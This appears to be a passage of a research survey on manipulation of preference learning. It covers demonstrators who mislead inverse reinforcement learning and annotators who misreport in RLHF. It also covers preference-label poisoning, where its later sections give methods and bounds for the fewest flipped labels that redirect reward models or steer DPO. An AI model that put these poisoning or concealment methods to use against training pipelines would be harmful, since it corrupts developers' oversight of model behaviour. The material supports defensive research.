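The robot serves the group, but each person cares about their own payoff, so honest demonstrations may not be their best choice. The weight w is high when people demonstrate a lot and the robot then acts only a little. When w is close to zero, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory implies that almost no way of combining demonstrations is safe from manipulation.

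Maximum-entropy IRL is easy to manipulate because it trains the robot to match the average behavior in its demonstrations. Suppose a robot learns from two demonstrations, and the first person visits the window 4 times. The second person wants the robot to visit it 10 times. Demonstrating 10 visits would bring the average to only 7, so they need to demonstrate 16. In general, the second person can get the average they want by demonstrating twice that number of visits, minus the number the first person demonstrated.

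If the first person wants 4 visits and expects the exaggeration, they can retaliate by cutting their own visits to 0, which lowers the average to 8. The second person then needs to show 20. The first can't go below 0, so the second gets the average they want unless they run out of time.

Having more demonstrators makes manipulation harder. If nine other people each show 4 visits, someone who wants an average of 10 would have to show 64 visits (100 − 36). If a demonstration lasts only 40 steps, they can show at most 40 visits, which gives an average of 7.6. This is still closer to 10 than the 4.6 they would get by honestly showing 10.

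Fickinger and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the second person's best demonstration, balancing the reward the person gets while demonstrating against the distance from the exaggerated target. They ran it on a 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40-step demonstrations, and set the second person's weights on the features to (0.9, 1, 0). When the first person's weights were (1, 0, 0), the second person did best by demonstrating honestly, because both people valued the first feature and the first person's demonstration already taught the robot to value it. When the first person's weights were (0, 0, 1), the first person cared only about a feature that was worthless to the second, and the best demonstration the program found was dishonest.

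One such case shows that the method can be manipulated, but two pairings on one small grid can't show how often this would happen. The simulated manipulator also had access to the first person's demonstration and the learner's method of combining the two demonstrations, which real people may not have.

### Why costly demonstrations encourage honesty

To lie in a demonstration, people have to do something they would rather not do. Fickinger and colleagues study this sacrifice in a simpler game with no grid. Each person repeatedly chooses from a few options, each of which gives that person a fixed reward. The robot sees the choices but not the rewards. It treats each person's most frequent choice as their vote and picks the winning option once for everyone.

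Suppose someone's best option is worth 0.5 to them and their second best is worth 0.4. To change their vote, they must choose something other than their favourite in at least half of their T turns, losing at least 0.1 each time, or 0.05T in total. The false vote can't gain them more than 0.5, since no outcome is worth more than that to them, so lying loses them more than it can gain if everyone has more than ten turns. Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also find that demonstrating a preference is somewhat less open to manipulation than stating it, even when people demonstrate only once. With three people and three options, a ninth of the possible combinations of preferences can be manipulated when people announce their choice but not when they must take that option for a turn.

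This protection depends on the robot acting only once. If it used the winning option 1,000 times, the possible gain from lying would be 1,000 times larger, and people would need more than 10,000 turns each to make lying unprofitable. A system that learns from a short period of observation and then runs for years gives people little reason to be honest. How much people lose by lying also depends on the kind of evidence they give. The resident who takes a detour every morning to hide a shortcut loses time each day, but an annotator can click on the worse answer as quickly as on the better one.

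Honest demonstrations don't guarantee a good decision either. Suppose two people value option A at 0.5 and option B at 0.45, and a third values A at 0 and B at 0.9. A wins two votes to one, although its total value is 1.0 and B's is 1.8. Fickinger and colleagues suggest the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, so that people gradually reveal their full ranking. This limits how far the result can fall short of the best total, but the limit loosens as the number of options grows.

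### Hiding a goal from an observer

In research on concealment, the demonstrator is usually a machine or an organisation, and the learner is an adversary. Forest rangers, for instance, need to protect animals without showing poachers where the animals are. The adversary uses the same kinds of IRL algorithm that developers use to learn what people want, so these studies also show how demonstrators can mislead those algorithms.

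Acting randomly is a poor way to hide a goal. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, examine an older method that makes behaviour as random as possible while still earning a set minimum reward. They prove that this produces the same behaviour as noisy rationality with a lower β. Skalse and Abate showed that misjudging β does not affect the ranking of policies, so an observer who knows exactly how often the agent takes each action can use maximum-entropy IRL to recover the correct ranking of all policies, however low the minimum reward.

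Chirra and colleagues' own method gives the observer false evidence. It defines an anti-reward, which is high for behaviour that a near-optimal agent would avoid. In their example, three destinations are worth 1, 2 and 3, and their anti-rewards are 4.15, 2.15 and 0.15. The agent maximises the anti-reward while keeping its expected true reward above a minimum that the user chooses. With a higher minimum, the agent gives up less true reward to deceive the observer, but its behaviour reveals more about what the true reward is.

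They tested the method against IQ-Learn, an IRL algorithm that works with few demonstrations, and against an algorithm derived from Ziebart and colleagues' that had exact information about the agent's behaviour. The table shows results for the second algorithm, with the same type of anti-reward as in the example. EPIC distance is 0 when two reward functions are equivalent and 1 when they are opposites, so good concealment means a low correlation and a high distance.

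| Simulated task | Correlation with true reward, random method | Correlation, anti-reward method | EPIC distance, random method | EPIC distance, anti-reward method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated problems | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Frozen Lake, 5-by-5 grid | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Four Rooms, 9-by-9 grid | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Network security | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

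On the network security task, the older method did slightly better than the new one on both measures, although the paper describes the new method as consistently better. These measures also don't capture everything an observer could use. According to Chirra and colleagues' theorem, an observer with exact information can rank all policies correctly under the random method, even where the correlation is only 0.09.

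Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, try to control which mistake the observer makes. They simulate a network of five machines, some of them decoys. An attacker watches how the machines respond to threats, infers their rewards and attacks the one that seems most valuable. The defender maximises reward plus a weighted deception term. One version of this term rewards behaviour that differs from the honest optimum, so that the attacker makes a mistake of any kind. Another rewards behaviour close to a pattern that makes a particular decoy look valuable, so that the attacker chooses that decoy. A third makes a real machine and a decoy look equally important.

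All three versions worked against the three algorithms that Kim and colleagues tried: apprenticeship learning (which also matches average features), maximum-entropy IRL, and a neural-network form of maximum-entropy IRL. They ran the neural-network attacker 100 times on networks with one real machine. Without deception, it found the real machine in at least 99 runs. With the general version at β = 0.4, it never did. With the version that promotes a particular decoy, it chose that decoy every time. With the version that makes two machines look alike, it chose the real machine in 36 runs and the decoy in 64. The defender kept 98.04 per cent of the best possible reward with the general version, 99.95 per cent with the version that promotes a decoy, and 99.99 per cent with the version that makes two machines look alike.

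The defender in this experiment seems to lose almost no reward by deceiving, partly because it can change the behaviour of decoys, which Kim and colleagues gave only 1 per cent of a real machine's rewards. A person hiding their own preferences has no decoys and must change behaviour that matters to them. More deception also didn't always help. When Kim and colleagues raised β from 0.4 to 0.9 in the general version, the attacker found the real machine in 42 runs.

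In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) consider a different type of observer, which uses a test from economics, based on Afriat's theorem, to check whether a series of choices could have come from someone making the best of a limited budget. In their example, an adversary sends interference to a radar and watches which signals it transmits in response. The adversary knows how well each signal would work, and wants to infer the hidden budget that limits the radar's choices. It has more confidence in a possible budget that passes the test comfortably than in one that barely passes, so the radar chooses signals that make its true budget barely pass.

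To hide its budget, the radar has to violate it. Pattanayak and colleagues calculate the smallest violation that reduces the true budget's passing margin by a chosen fraction. In a simulation with 100 rounds, small violations could reduce the margin a lot, and reducing it further required larger ones. But the paper does not report how far the adversary's final estimate was from the true budget, and a true budget that barely passes might still be close to that estimate.

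### Observers who adapt

Most of these experiments use observers that don't account for deception, but Chirra and colleagues also tested two that do. Each clustered the places the agent visited, then inferred a reward from a single cluster. One observer picked the cluster at random, and the other picked the most visited. Both did worse than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but they were simple first attempts, and a more sophisticated observer might do better.

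An observer who later learns the truth is harder to fool. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses gridworlds in which an observer sees the first part of a trip and guesses the destination. The observer then learns the real destination and updates its model before the next trip. Existing concealment methods became much less effective against this observer. Reacting to the observer's latest guess helped at first, but the deceiver kept falling behind because the observer had already improved. The paper's own method also learns from how the observer has changed over several trips, and it continued to deceive the observer without making the routes much less efficient. Developers who learn people's preferences are in a weaker position than this observer because nobody shows them the true reward.

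A learner can instead try to provoke informative behaviour. If rangers always patrol in the same way, two poachers with different aims may behave identically, and the difference may appear only when the patrols change. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that in some games, a learner that watches responses to only one fixed strategy cannot learn enough to plan well, however many responses it observes. Their learner keeps choosing the strategy it expects to be most informative. Its planning losses shrink roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations roughly halve them. It matched or beat most alternatives in a simulated anti-poaching task. But Bergerault and colleagues assume the poacher responds to each patrol according to their real aims, apart from some noise. A poacher who knew the rangers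 were testing them could respond misleadingly.

### Missing evidence from people

The only human demonstrators in these studies are Ho and colleagues' participants, who were trying to help. They adjusted their behaviour for an observer without being trained to, so it is plausible that people could also adjust it to mislead an observer. But misleading a shared system is harder, because people must also guess what the other demonstrators will do and how the system will combine the evidence.

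No published experiments from 2025 or 2026 seem to involve people deliberately misleading an IRL system, or to test such deception on a system as large as Google Maps' route model. The simulations remain small. Kim and colleagues' network has only five machines, each with four conditions and three actions, though these make 248,832 combinations.

It is hard to say whether the resident of the quiet street could keep the shortcut hidden by taking detours, because that depends on how the route planner learns. If it learns one value for all quiet streets, a few detours will make almost no difference among millions of trips. If it learns a separate value for each street, the few people who drive there will determine that value. Methods that tolerate a minority of corrupted demonstrations would not help if most of the street's residents took the detour.

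## Annotators who misreport to gain influence

Annotators lose nothing by answering a comparison falsely, unlike when they give a misleading demonstration, so whether they have a reason to lie depends mostly on how developers combine their answers.

Suppose five employees compare answers to train a chatbot that all of them will use. Each employee's weight on formality is the reward they get from one more unit of it. The true weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the developers take the mean, they train the chatbot with a weight of 0.4. If the last employee reports a weight of 5.0, the mean rises to 1.28. This is more than that employee wants, and reporting 1.6 would bring the mean to 0.6. The median stays at 0.4 with either report. The last employee can't raise it with any report, and a report below 0.4 would lower it, so this employee has no reason to lie if the developers use the median.

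Developers don't normally ask annotators for their weights, but under the Bradley–Terry model annotators can exaggerate them by choosing more consistently. If two answers differ only in formality, by one unit, an honest employee with a weight of 0.6 picks the more formal one 65 per cent of the time. Picking it 83 per cent of the time implies a weight of 1.6, and picking it 99.3 per cent of the time implies a weight of 5.0.

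### How one annotator can ruin the result

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study k annotators who each compare n fixed pairs of answers. An honest annotator chooses according to their true reward function, with the usual Bradley–Terry noise. A strategic one chooses as if they had a different reward function. A method is strategyproof if, for every annotator and whatever the others do,

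average value to the annotator after honest choices ≥ average value to the annotator after any misreport

A method is ε-strategyproof if an annotator can gain at most a small amount ε by lying. The developers aim to maximise social welfare, which here means the average reward across annotators.

The paper's simplest example has two annotators. The first values only clarity and the second values only warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.5 units of each quality, while answer B has 0.75 units of clarity and no warmth. If both annotators are honest, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so the developers' method chooses A, which is worth 0.5 to the first annotator. If the first annotator instead pretends to dislike warmth, reporting a weight of −1 for it, the reported total for A falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first annotator then gets 0.75 and the second gets nothing. A similar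 lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator.

The damage from misreporting can be much larger than the liar's gain. Suppose ten annotators value only clarity and an eleventh values only warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.9999 units of clarity. Answer B has 0.01 units of warmth and 0.99995 units of rhyme, which nobody values. The eleventh annotator pretends to value rhyme with a weight of 10, the highest the method accepts. The reported totals are 9.999 for A and 9.9995 for B, so the method chooses B. This lowers the true total from 9.999 to 0.01, while the liar gains only 0.01.

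Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that a single strategic annotator can make an existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, almost arbitrarily bad. The construction works because the honest annotators' preferences are weak compared with the strongest preference the method accepts. If the ten had also valued clarity with a weight of 10, the lie would have failed.

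### The price of ruling out lies

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, covers voting rules that don't use chance and allow at least three candidates to win. If no voter can ever gain by misstating their ranking under such a rule, then one fixed voter decides every outcome.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any strategyproof RLHF method would provide a strategyproof voting rule. They turn each candidate into an answer and each voter into an annotator, who values their first choice at 1, their second at slightly less than 1, and the rest at almost 0. The answer the method chooses wins the vote. Since annotators can't gain by lying, voters can't either, so the method must either follow one annotator's preferences or always choose between the same two answers.

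Both kinds of method can do very badly. Suppose there are five annotators and the method always chooses the first one's favorite. The first annotator likes A best and B almost as much, and the other four put B first and A last. The method chooses A, which has a total value of about 1, although B's total is almost 5. A method that can only choose between A and B does badly if all five annotators want C and value A and B at almost nothing.

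Picking an annotator at random and following their choice doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the five annotators have different favourites but the same second choice. The second choice has a total value of almost 5, compared with about 1 for each favourite, but no annotator would pick it.

In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data the developers collect. With 100 annotators, that is at most 1%. This limit doesn't measure how often real annotators disagree in ways that produce the worst case.

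### The pessimistic median algorithm

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by restricting the kinds of problem their method has to handle. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) for each annotator, which is the set of reward weights that makes that annotator's recorded choices most probable. A limited number of choices can't determine the weights exactly, so the algorithm also calculates a range of plausible weights for each annotator. Taking one plausible set of weights from each annotator and finding the median for each feature gives a possible set of group weights. The algorithm considers every set it could get this way, judges each policy by the set under which that policy scores lowest, and chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest.

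The method assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of features, that the developers already know those features, and that the average feature values policies can achieve form a box, or hyperrectangle. The box condition means that any level of one feature can go with any level of another. If the features are formality and length, for example, developers must be able to train a chatbot that is formal and brief as well as one that is formal and long-winded.

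Under this condition, the best policy maximizes every feature with a positive group weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Taking the median therefore amounts to a separate majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature, and annotators can't gain by voting against what they want. The condition also excludes the examples behind the 1/k limit, in which each answer had a feature of its own and choosing one answer meant giving up the others. But the condition is strict, because many features of real answers conflict, such as thoroughness and brevity.

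The third assumption is that the data has good coverage, meaning that each annotator's comparisons vary enough to reveal their weights on every feature. If an annotator only sees pairs of equally formal answers, the developers can't learn how much that annotator values formality. Guarantees for ordinary RLHF usually require good coverage only of the best policy, but here a lie could lead to any policy, so the data must cover every policy.

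When these assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

gain from lying ≤ constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features and κ is higher when coverage is worse. Four times as many comparisons per annotator halve this limit. If the algorithm knew everyone's reported weights exactly, it would be fully strategyproof. With estimated weights, an error can push a median to the wrong side of zero, which sometimes leaves a small opening for a lie.

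A second guarantee limits the loss of welfare. One part of the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of annotators. The other is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of comparisons each one makes, so doubling the number of annotators requires about four times as many comparisons from each to keep this part the same.

The first part depends on the median approaching the mean as more annotators join. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that this happens for weights drawn from any distribution without heavy tails, but it doesn't if the distribution is lopsided. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators have a weight of −0.1 on some feature and 20 have a weight of 1. The mean is 0.12, so welfare is highest with as much of the feature as possible. The median is −0.1, so the algorithm provides as little as possible, and recruiting more annotators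 from the same population doesn't help. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far above or below it each weight is, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect how strongly some annotators honestly care.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons instead of fitting separate weights for each annotator. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the resulting scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating another answer. The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. The result holds because fitting the Bradley–Terry model makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its recorded number, so answers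 with more wins get higher scores.

Voters can manipulate a Borda count by ranking a strong rival lower than they think it deserves. Suppose three annotators prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to A to C. A beats B in 60 per cent of comparisons and C in all of them, so A's Borda count is 0.8. B beats A in 40 per cent and C in all of them, so B's count is 0.7. If the two annotators who prefer B choose C over A, A's count drops to 0.6 and B wins.

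Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which people might have a good reason to misreport their preferences. A chatbot gives advice on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. They would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The students who need the grant care about it far more, but a Borda count depends on how often an answer wins, not on how much people care. Developers would therefore train the chatbot to mention the grant less. A low-income student who understood this might vote against every popular answer that left it out.

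They also propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, which can show developers where annotators disagree. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two sets of data were combined. The method detects disagreement, but it doesn't give annotators more reason to report their preferences honestly.

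### When annotators can only choose a side

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent result that is more favorable to RLHF. It assumes that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, and that the trained model faces the same mix of two-way choices as the annotators did. It proves that the model then benefits or harms each person, on average, exactly as much as if it had settled each choice by picking a random annotator and doing what that annotator chose.

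If honest annotators would always choose the answer they prefer, the only way to lie is to choose the other one. Lying then makes the model more likely to give the answer they like less, so they do best by being honest. As annotators' choices become less noisy, RLHF therefore approaches a strategyproof rule, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call "voting by issues" because it settles each choice separately.

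When honest choices are noisy, annotators can also misrepresent how strongly they feel. An annotator who would honestly pick tactful answers 70 per cent of the time could pick them every time. With 100 equally weighted annotators, this would make the trained model about 0.3 percentage points more likely to choose tactful answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that an annotator always gains by exaggerating more, so there is no best amount of exaggeration. But if everyone exaggerates as much as possible, the outcome is the same as if each annotator had simply chosen a side every time.

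The two papers reach different conclusions because they assume different uses of the reward model. The Borda result matters most when developers look for the single answer with the highest score. In the example with three answers, the two annotators who chose C over A lost nothing by lying, because the chatbot would only ever give the top answer and C had no chance of winning. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting, the trained model also chooses between A and C, and the lie makes it choose C more often. Averaged over all pairs, the two annotators do worse than if they had been honest. A chatbot is closer to the first setting because it writes its own answers and training pushes it towards high-scoring ones, although the drift penalty stops it from always giving the top answer.

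Voting by issues can also greatly reduce welfare, because a majority with a weak preference usually gets its way over a few people who strongly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from following a randomly chosen annotator has no upper limit in such cases. In four real datasets, however, they found that following a random annotator lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. The datasets covered kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems, and chatbot answers compared by 2,387 annotators.

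### Giving more weight to accurate annotators

Developers can also try to change what annotators gain from honesty. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask annotators to state the probability that one answer is better than another. The developers then release the chatbot, learn from customers which answer really was better, and update each annotator's weight:

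new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where α sets how quickly weights change. An annotator who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 if they report 0.7, and 0.30 if they report 1, so exaggerating costs them influence. Hao and Duan prove that honesty is best under this rule, and that over time the combined judgments become about as accurate, on average, as those of the best annotator. They tested it only on randomly generated preferences.

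Taking the median of annotators' reports would not encourage honesty if, as the paper assumes, annotators want as much weight as possible and don't otherwise care how the chatbot behaves. Everyone would try to report the median value, so all the reports would converge on some arbitrary number.

The rule is hard to use in practice because every round must have a right answer, and developers must learn it afterwards. On questions of taste, the rule takes influence away from annotators who sincerely hold minority views. Suppose customers prefer the blunter answer 70 per cent of the time and one annotator always gives it a probability of 30 per cent. With five annotators and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula for α would leave her with about a seventh of the influence of a colleague who always said 70 per cent. This treats annotators as sources of evidence. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*,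 a 2026 paper, distinguishes that role from one in which annotators have authority over how the system should behave. Reducing someone's influence for disagreeing with the majority is much harder to justify in the second role.

### Charging for influence

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups that share a model and its costs, such as departments in a company. They show that without payments, groups can usually gain by misreporting. Their solution is to charge each group for the harm it does to the others:

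payment = others' welfare without the group − others' welfare with it

where welfare includes the penalty for drift. In the example of clarity and warmth, and leaving the drift penalty aside, the first annotator pays nothing when honest, because the second would have chosen A anyway. If the first annotator lies and B wins, the second loses 0.5, so the first has to pay 0.5. This leaves the liar with 0.25, compared with 0.5 for being honest.

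Sun and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. In one experiment, a simulated group that wanted harmless answers shared the model with another that wanted funny ones. A group could get a model more to its liking by overstating its size or exaggerating how much its preferences differed from the other group's, but the payments cancelled the gain.

To calculate the payments exactly, the provider has to retrain the model once for each group, leaving that group out, so ten groups would require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest using saved versions of the model from the main run instead, which weakens the guarantee of honesty. They also suggest stopping the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may leave the provider owing money to some groups. Payments are also better suited to organisations that buy a service than to annotators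 who earn a wage, since few annotators would pay their employer for influence over a chatbot.

### Paying annotators to agree with their peers

Peer prediction pays annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's, so developers don't need to know the right answer. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a version for comparisons. Suppose one annotator compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first annotator prefers A, then A is probably better than B, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The first annotator therefore gains 2 for reporting A if C beat B, and loses 2 if C beat A. If the chances of these results are 60 and 40 per cent, reporting A earns 0.4 on average, while reporting B loses 0.4.

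Chen and colleagues prove that annotators earn the most by answering honestly if everyone else does too. This is weaker than strategyproofness, which requires honesty to be best whatever the others do. For example, if everyone reversed their answers, they would earn just as much as if everyone told the truth. The proof also assumes that annotators share an underlying ranking, apart from noise, and care only about their average pay. An annotator who prefers tactful answers but knows that most colleagues prefer blunt ones could earn more by reporting the majority's view. Someone who wants to influence the chatbot may be willing to give up a small bonus.

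Annotators who care only about money may not try to maximize their average score. If a company pays a bonus only above a certain score, the strategy most likely to reach it may differ from the one with the highest average. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) found that no existing peer-prediction method naturally guarantees honesty under such pay schemes without strong assumptions. They designed a method that guarantees it when there are only two possible answers. Cai and Li point out that research on annotators' incentives usually assumes professionals under contract, but preference data can also come from ordinary users, who may not be paid.

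### Whether annotators do this in practice

None of the papers cited here reports catching a real annotator who misreported to gain influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive to misreport from voting theory, and Sun and colleagues simulate the misreporting. Hao and Duan offer analogies, such as people who give extreme ratings to shift an average and weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency in real preference data, which is a different problem from deliberate misreporting.

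Checks for inconsistency could make the problem worse, because they can remove honest annotators with mild preferences and keep those who exaggerate. An employee who always picks the more formal answer will choose the same way when a question is repeated, while one who honestly reports a mild preference may not.

Many paid annotators probably have little reason to lie, because one person among hundreds has almost no influence on the result and may never use the finished chatbot. The incentive is stronger when a few groups share a model and know what they want from it, like the departments in Sun and colleagues' example. To test how people respond, researchers could tell some annotators that their choices will shape a chatbot they have to use, and tell others that the choices are only for practice. They could then check whether the first group chooses more consistently.

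## How many false preference labels it takes to redirect a reward model

A saboteur who works as an annotator can label the worse of two answers as better, but can't rewrite the answers. The damage depends on how many labels they have to flip before the reward model ranks the answers differently.

In the earlier example, 100 people compared answers A and B, and 70 preferred A, which put A's reward 0.85 above B's. If an attacker flips 20 of those 70 labels, the vote is tied and the gap is zero. One more flip makes it 49 to 51, and B's reward is now 0.04 higher than A's. Each flip takes a vote from A and gives it to B, which narrows A's 40-vote lead by two, so 21 flips are enough to reverse it. An attacker who could only add votes would need 41 new ones for B.

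Doing this takes at least 21 flips because all 100 comparisons are between the same two answers. In a real dataset, most comparisons involve different pairs of answers, so some flips have a larger effect than others, and the attacker can choose which labels to flip.

### Why some flips count for more than others

Suppose the reward is a weight w times a single feature, formality, and that one answer in a pair is more formal than the other by x units. Training adjusts w according to the gradient, which is the slope of the loss. If the label favours the more formal answer, this pair contributes −x × σ(−wx) to the gradient. If the attacker flips the label, it contributes x × σ(wx). The difference is

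x × [σ(wx) + σ(−wx)] = x

because the two probabilities add up to 1. The weight w has dropped out, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same amount throughout training, and the attacker can add up the effects of several flips in advance. With more features, x becomes a list of differences, one for each feature. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove the equivalent result for DPO with log-linear policies, in which an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. There the shift is τ times the feature difference. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes defences for DPO against an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels.

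Training stops when the pairs' contributions sum to zero. At that point, the total number of units by which the model predicts more formal answers will win equals the total in the labels, so the labels affect w only through that total.

Suppose a dataset has 60 pairs that differ by 1 unit of formality and 20 that differ by 2, for a total of 100 units. Annotators choose the more formal answer in 70 per cent of the pairs in each group, so formal answers win 42 units in the first group and 28 in the second, or 70 in total. A weight of zero would predict 50, so the fitted weight is positive. An attacker who flips 21 labels in the first group lowers the total to 49, which makes the weight negative. Flipping only 11 labels, ten in the second group and one in the first, also lowers the total to 49 and produces exactly the same fitted weight.

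### The cheapest set of flips

Kusaka and colleagues turn this into a general method for finding the smallest attack. They start with a crude attack that already produces the reward function the attacker wants. Let d be a list of the changes it makes to the labels, with one entry for each pair, and let Φ be a table of feature differences, with a row for each feature and a column for each pair. The cheapest equivalent attack, z, solves

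minimise the size of z, subject to Φz = Φd and every label staying between 0 and 1

The condition Φz = Φd means that the two attacks shift the total for each feature by the same amount, so they lead to the same fitted rewards. For example, a crude attack might flip two pairs. The first flip shifts the totals by 1 unit of formality and 1 of length, and the second shifts them by 1 unit of formality and −1 of length. The shifts in length cancel out, so flipping a single pair that shifts formality by 2 and leaves length unchanged has the same effect.

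This is a convex programme, which standard software can solve reliably even when it is large. Kusaka and colleagues make it convex by letting labels take fractional values, which represent the share of annotators who prefer an answer. If each pair has only one annotator, the attacker has to round the solution to whole flips, which makes it less exact.

They also derive limits on the cost. Part of a crude attack has no effect on the fitted rewards, because its shifts cancel out. Let Pd be what is left of d after removing that part. Ignoring signs,

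minimum flips ≥ (sum of squared entries of Pd) / (largest entry of Pd)

With a single feature, this lower bound is the required shift divided by the largest feature difference. In the formality example it is 21/2, or 10.5, so an attack needs at least 11 flips to produce the same weight.

For the upper bound, suppose first that the attacker simply uses Pd as the attack. This works if all the labels stay between 0 and 1, and the cost is then the sum of its entries, again ignoring signs. If some labels would go outside that range, the attacker can mix Pd with the crude attack:

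minimum flips ≤ sum of the entries of (αd + aPd) / (α + a)

Here α is the furthest that any label would go outside the range, and a is the smallest distance between any label in the crude attack and 0 or 1. The minimum cost is also never more than the cost of the crude attack. When each pair has one annotator, every label is 0 or 1, so a is zero and the formula normally gives the cost of the crude attack. The upper bound then doesn't guarantee any saving. In tests on random data, however, the minimum cost was always between the lower bound and the sum of the entries of Pd, and those two values differed by a factor of about three or four.

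### Why large datasets help the attacker

The condition Φz = Φd contains one equation for each feature and one unknown for each pair. If there are 100,000 pairs and 1,000 features, the attacker has a huge number of equivalent attacks. If there are at least as many independent features as pairs, the crude attack is the only solution. Kusaka and colleagues prove that when the features are fixed, adding more of them can never reduce the number of false labels an attack needs. On random data, attacks could use fewer false labels than the crude attack once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

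They then tested the method on language models from 2023 and 2024. The crude attack was RLHFPoison (Wang and colleagues, 2024), which flipped 5 per cent of the labels to make a model write longer answers. The table shows how many fewer flips their method used, and how much longer each attack made the answers than those of a model trained on the original labels.

| Dataset | Model | Flips saved | Extra length, crude attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
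|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 comparisons) | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 7B | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 13B | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF (160,800 comparisons) | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 2 7B | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The larger dataset allowed larger savings, as the theory predicts. On HH-RLHF, 5 per cent is 8,040 labels, and the method reduced that to about 5,600 at best. On a third dataset, with 3,820 comparisons, the method saved nothing because even the smallest model had more features than training comparisons.

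On HH-RLHF, the attack that flipped fewer labels was also weaker. With Phi-3.5-mini, it used 30 per cent fewer flips than the crude attack and had about half the effect. The main results don't include the crude attack with that smaller number of flips, so it is hard to tell how much choosing the labels more carefully helped the attacker.

### Steering DPO towards a chosen policy

Yang, Xu and Lai study an attacker who wants DPO to produce a particular target policy. The attacker first calculates g, the gradient of the loss at the target policy with the original labels. Flipping a label shifts this gradient. Training on the poisoned data will end at the target only if the gradient there is zero, so the attacker needs a set of flips whose shifts add up to −g. Each label can be flipped only once, so there may be no such set. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method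 can do it efficiently in every case.

It is easier to show that an attack needs at least a certain number of flips. Yang and colleagues assume that each answer's list of features has a length of at most 1, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2τ, and

number of flips ≥ (length of g) / 2τ

If g has a length of 6, the attacker needs at least 3 flips when τ is 1 and at least 30 when τ is 0.1. But lowering τ also reduces how much the comparisons contribute to g, so lowering τ alone may not protect developers.

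They derive a tighter limit from how similar the comparisons are. Let B be the largest shift that any one flip causes, and let μ be the greatest similarity between the directions of any two shifts, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. Then K flips can't shift the gradient by more than

B × √(K + μK(K − 1))

The paper measured a μ of 0.807 for a random set of 401 comparisons from the public Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and 0.263 for a set of 401 chosen for variety. If B is 1, seven flips could shift the gradient by at most 6.4 in the random set and 4.2 in the varied one. Variety therefore lowers the maximum shift an attacker can get from a given number of flips. But it also makes the right flips easier to find, because the faster of the paper's two search methods tends to confuse similar comparisons. That method did consistently better on the varied set.

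Developers could use these limits to prove that a small number of flips can't produce a given policy. But g depends on the target, so they would need a separate calculation for every policy they were worried about.

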